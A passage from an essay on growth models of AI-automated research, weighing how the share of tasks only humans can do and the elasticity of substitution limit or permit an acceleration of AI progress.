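Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, aᵢ is its importance, and the integral adds up all the tasks. Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the amounts of capital (machines and software) and labor used on the task, and kᵢ and lᵢ are how productive that capital and labor are. Z covers other influences on productivity.

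The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is zero, production requires all tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is below one, every task is essential, so output stays finite even if machines do all the other tasks infinitely well.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily machines replace workers. They also point to computers' share of US business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if other tasks limit how useful extra computing power is.

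#### Unlimited software

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. With σ at 0.3, the gain would be just under 1%, and even unlimited productivity in cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth.

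#### The connection to Amdahl's law

With σ at zero, the formula in the software example gives no gain, however many tasks AI takes over. Amdahl's law allows some gain because it assumes that people put the time they save into the remaining work, whereas the software calculation leaves everyone in their old jobs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes both effects in a model of AI research. If h is the share of tasks that only humans can do and AI labor is unlimited, a fixed staff can raise research output by at most a factor of

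(1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) = (1/h) × (1/h)^(σ/(1−σ))

The first factor on the right, 1/h, is the limit from Amdahl's law, and the second is Jones and Tonetti's gain from unlimited productivity. When σ is zero, the second factor equals 1, so the right side reduces to 1/h.

| Human-only share | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 130,000 |

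Tadepalli takes a baseline of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Real research would run into other limits long before it became 130,000 times as fast. But the table shows that someone who knew exactly how many tasks still needed people could be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of a thousand. Evidence on how far AI laboratories can substitute one research task for another is therefore as important as a list of the tasks AI can't do.

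### Slow and explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. In their model, new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. They run the model once with machines improving as they have in US business as a whole, and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as in the computer industry.

| | Like US business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
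|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |

If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls toward the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. But in the slower simulation, having to do these tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years. Tasks that are never automated can matter very little for a long time if automation is still far from reaching them.

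These figures come from a preliminary draft and depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks industries had automated in each decade. They estimate that in US business, machines improve at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, but this minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated.

The model also treats all ideas alike. Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that companies have strong incentives to direct innovation at the tasks that slow them down. The model has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Coey also doubts that relationships estimated from decades of past data will stay the same once AI changes how people do research.

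*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive. Better AI software, for example, can help researchers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

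In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The simulated software research has no lagging tasks, so this doesn't show that a few of them would be harmless in AI research. A more relevant finding from the same work is that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that this result is about what could happen in principle.

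Jones and Tonetti don't rule out an explosion either. In their model, growth explodes if the following ratio is above one:

(yearly improvement of people + x/(1−σ)) / initial growth of total output

Here x is the rate at which machines take over the tasks that people still do. It is about 1.7% a year for US business and 4% in the computer-industry simulation, which gives ratios of roughly 1 and 2. The rate at which the human share shrinks is therefore crucial even in the more pessimistic model.

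### How quickly the human share must shrink

Tadepalli calculates how fast this has to happen in AI research. New ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs more and more research just to keep progress steady. In recent years, staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If staff and computing power stop growing, AI has to supply that growth, and the ceiling set by the human-only tasks has to rise at least as quickly. The condition is

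rate at which h shrinks > (1 − σ) × growth rate of research input

The growth rate is 0.86 a year in logarithmic terms, or a factor of about 2.4 a year. With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the human-only share has to halve at least every 25 months. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it has to halve at least every 14 months, and under Amdahl's law at least every 10 months.

Suppose two laboratories both start with a human-only share of 10%. The share halves every seven months in one and every four years in the other. The table shows how far each laboratory's ceiling rises in two years.

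| | Human-only share after 2 years | Rise in ceiling, σ = 0 | Rise in ceiling, σ = 0.61 | Rise needed for steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 7 months | 0.9% | 11-fold | 440-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Halves every 4 years | 7.1% | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 5.6-fold |

The first laboratory meets the condition at both values of σ, so the human-only tasks won't stop its research from accelerating. The second doesn't meet it at either value, so its progress will eventually slow down.

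However, the second laboratory could take a long time to reach the ceiling if it starts with little AI labor, because its research output would start far below it. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling is 10 times what the staff could do alone, and with steady progress the laboratory would reach it in at most 3.4 years. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times that amount, and reaching it would take up to 14 years. The human-only tasks might therefore hardly affect research until long after all the other tasks had been automated.

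#### Estimates of the actual speed

Jones and Tonetti's automation rates give halving times of about 41 years for US business and 17 years for the computer industry. Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is about seven months. This difference accounts for much of the gap between the slow and explosive forecasts.

Tadepalli derives the estimate from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond each length. By this method, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but he attributes only 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

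The assumption about length is the weakest part of the calculation. On OSWorld 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index, the time a task takes a person poorly predicted whether AI could do it. If a few short tasks remain difficult for AI, people will still have to do them even as time horizons lengthen. The human-only share could halve every seven months until it reached, say, 1%, and then stop shrinking. Research would meet Tadepalli's condition for years, but the remaining human-only tasks would then keep it from speeding up beyond a fixed limit.

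A company's own records provide a more direct estimate. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI did 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate that would halve it about every 12 months. That is fast enough if σ is 0.3 or higher, but not under Amdahl's law. However, five months is a very short period, and the easiest work was presumably automated first. AI also had more computing power by August, whereas Tadepalli's condition assumes a fixed amount.

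#### Why automating more tasks isn't enough

The second condition in Tadepalli's model is that AI must become able to do more research with the same computing power. Otherwise, further automation only spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

Tadepalli expresses both conditions as ratios that must exceed one for progress to accelerate. His baseline values are 3.45 for the human-only share and 1.07 for efficiency. Both ratios exceed one in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges. The human-only share is the sole obstacle in 7% of simulations, and efficiency is in 37%. This suggests that lagging tasks are less likely than slow efficiency gains to prevent an explosion, but he warns that the data are too poor to treat these percentages as probabilities.

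The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which Newman and Greenblatt both considered a serious limit. It doesn't allow for AI with much better research taste than any person, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a similar framework, leaves modeling research taste for future work too.

### Whether partly automated research shortens the tail

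So far, the halving times have been held fixed. But faster AI research may automate the remaining tasks sooner, unless automating them requires the skills that AI lacks.

Suppose people without AI would need ten years of research to automate the last task, and AI makes everything it can do 8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, how long the research takes with AI depends on how much of it consists of the last task itself.

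| Share of the research that still needs people | Time to automate the last task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 5.6 years |
| 100% | 10 years |

Feedback therefore shortens the tail a lot for some weak spots and hardly at all for others. Researchers often don't need a skill themselves to teach it to a model. When Newman asked whether an AI researcher would have to be a superhuman writer to improve later models' creative writing, Greenblatt replied that human researchers don't need to be, and he expected the same to be true of vision. Improving a model's vision mostly requires writing code, building training data and running experiments, so vision probably belongs near the top of the table.

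Research taste may belong further down. Teaching a model to choose experiments well takes taste, because researchers have to decide which training methods to try and whether the results are real. The share is unlikely to be 100%, since much of the work is still programming, and a model with mediocre taste can help if people check its suggestions. But Newman's point about early milestones applies here, because researchers have to create the first AI with excellent judgment with help only from AI systems that lack it.

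### Working around the last tasks

Laboratories can also reduce the human share without automating the last tasks, most simply by no longer doing those tasks. One reader answered Newman by comparing AI research to the invention of airplanes. Evolution takes millions of years to produce a new kind of flying animal, but engineers used different methods that worked within years. An AI laboratory could similarly look for methods that don't depend on slow human judgment.

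Newman replied that models in 2025 were nowhere near able to plan around their own limitations like this. People could do the planning for them, but the substitute approach would still have to achieve the same result. Newman doubted that finding better algorithms through many small experiments would be enough, because some parts of the work might not improve that way.

A laboratory can also redesign a task so that people do less of it. Coey suggests that people and AI might do bottleneck tasks together, which Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow for. Suppose a task takes 10% of the original working time, and AI learns to do nine tenths of it. People then spend 1% of the original time on it, and the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from 10 times to 100 times. A count of the tasks AI can't do alone would miss most of this improvement, because it would still include this task.

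Moving more people to the remaining tasks speeds up research only if those people can do the tasks well. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, ten of whom choose research directions full-time while the other 90 do work that AI then takes over. If the 90 are just as good at choosing directions, the laboratory can make those decisions ten times as fast. If they can't do it at all, and the laboratory can't substitute other work, research doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law would suggest a maximum speedup of ten times because it assumes that everyone can switch.

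Tadepalli notes that ordinary growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, so his model separates tasks that AI can do from tasks it can't. But the model still treats all human researchers as interchangeable, and may therefore overestimate how much laboratories gain by moving staff to the last tasks.

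Hiring more experts has limits too. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results. Two researchers who discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one. A laboratory could easily split the checking of 1,000 experimental results among 100 people. Splitting a decision about what to train next would be much harder, because each person would need to understand most of the same evidence.
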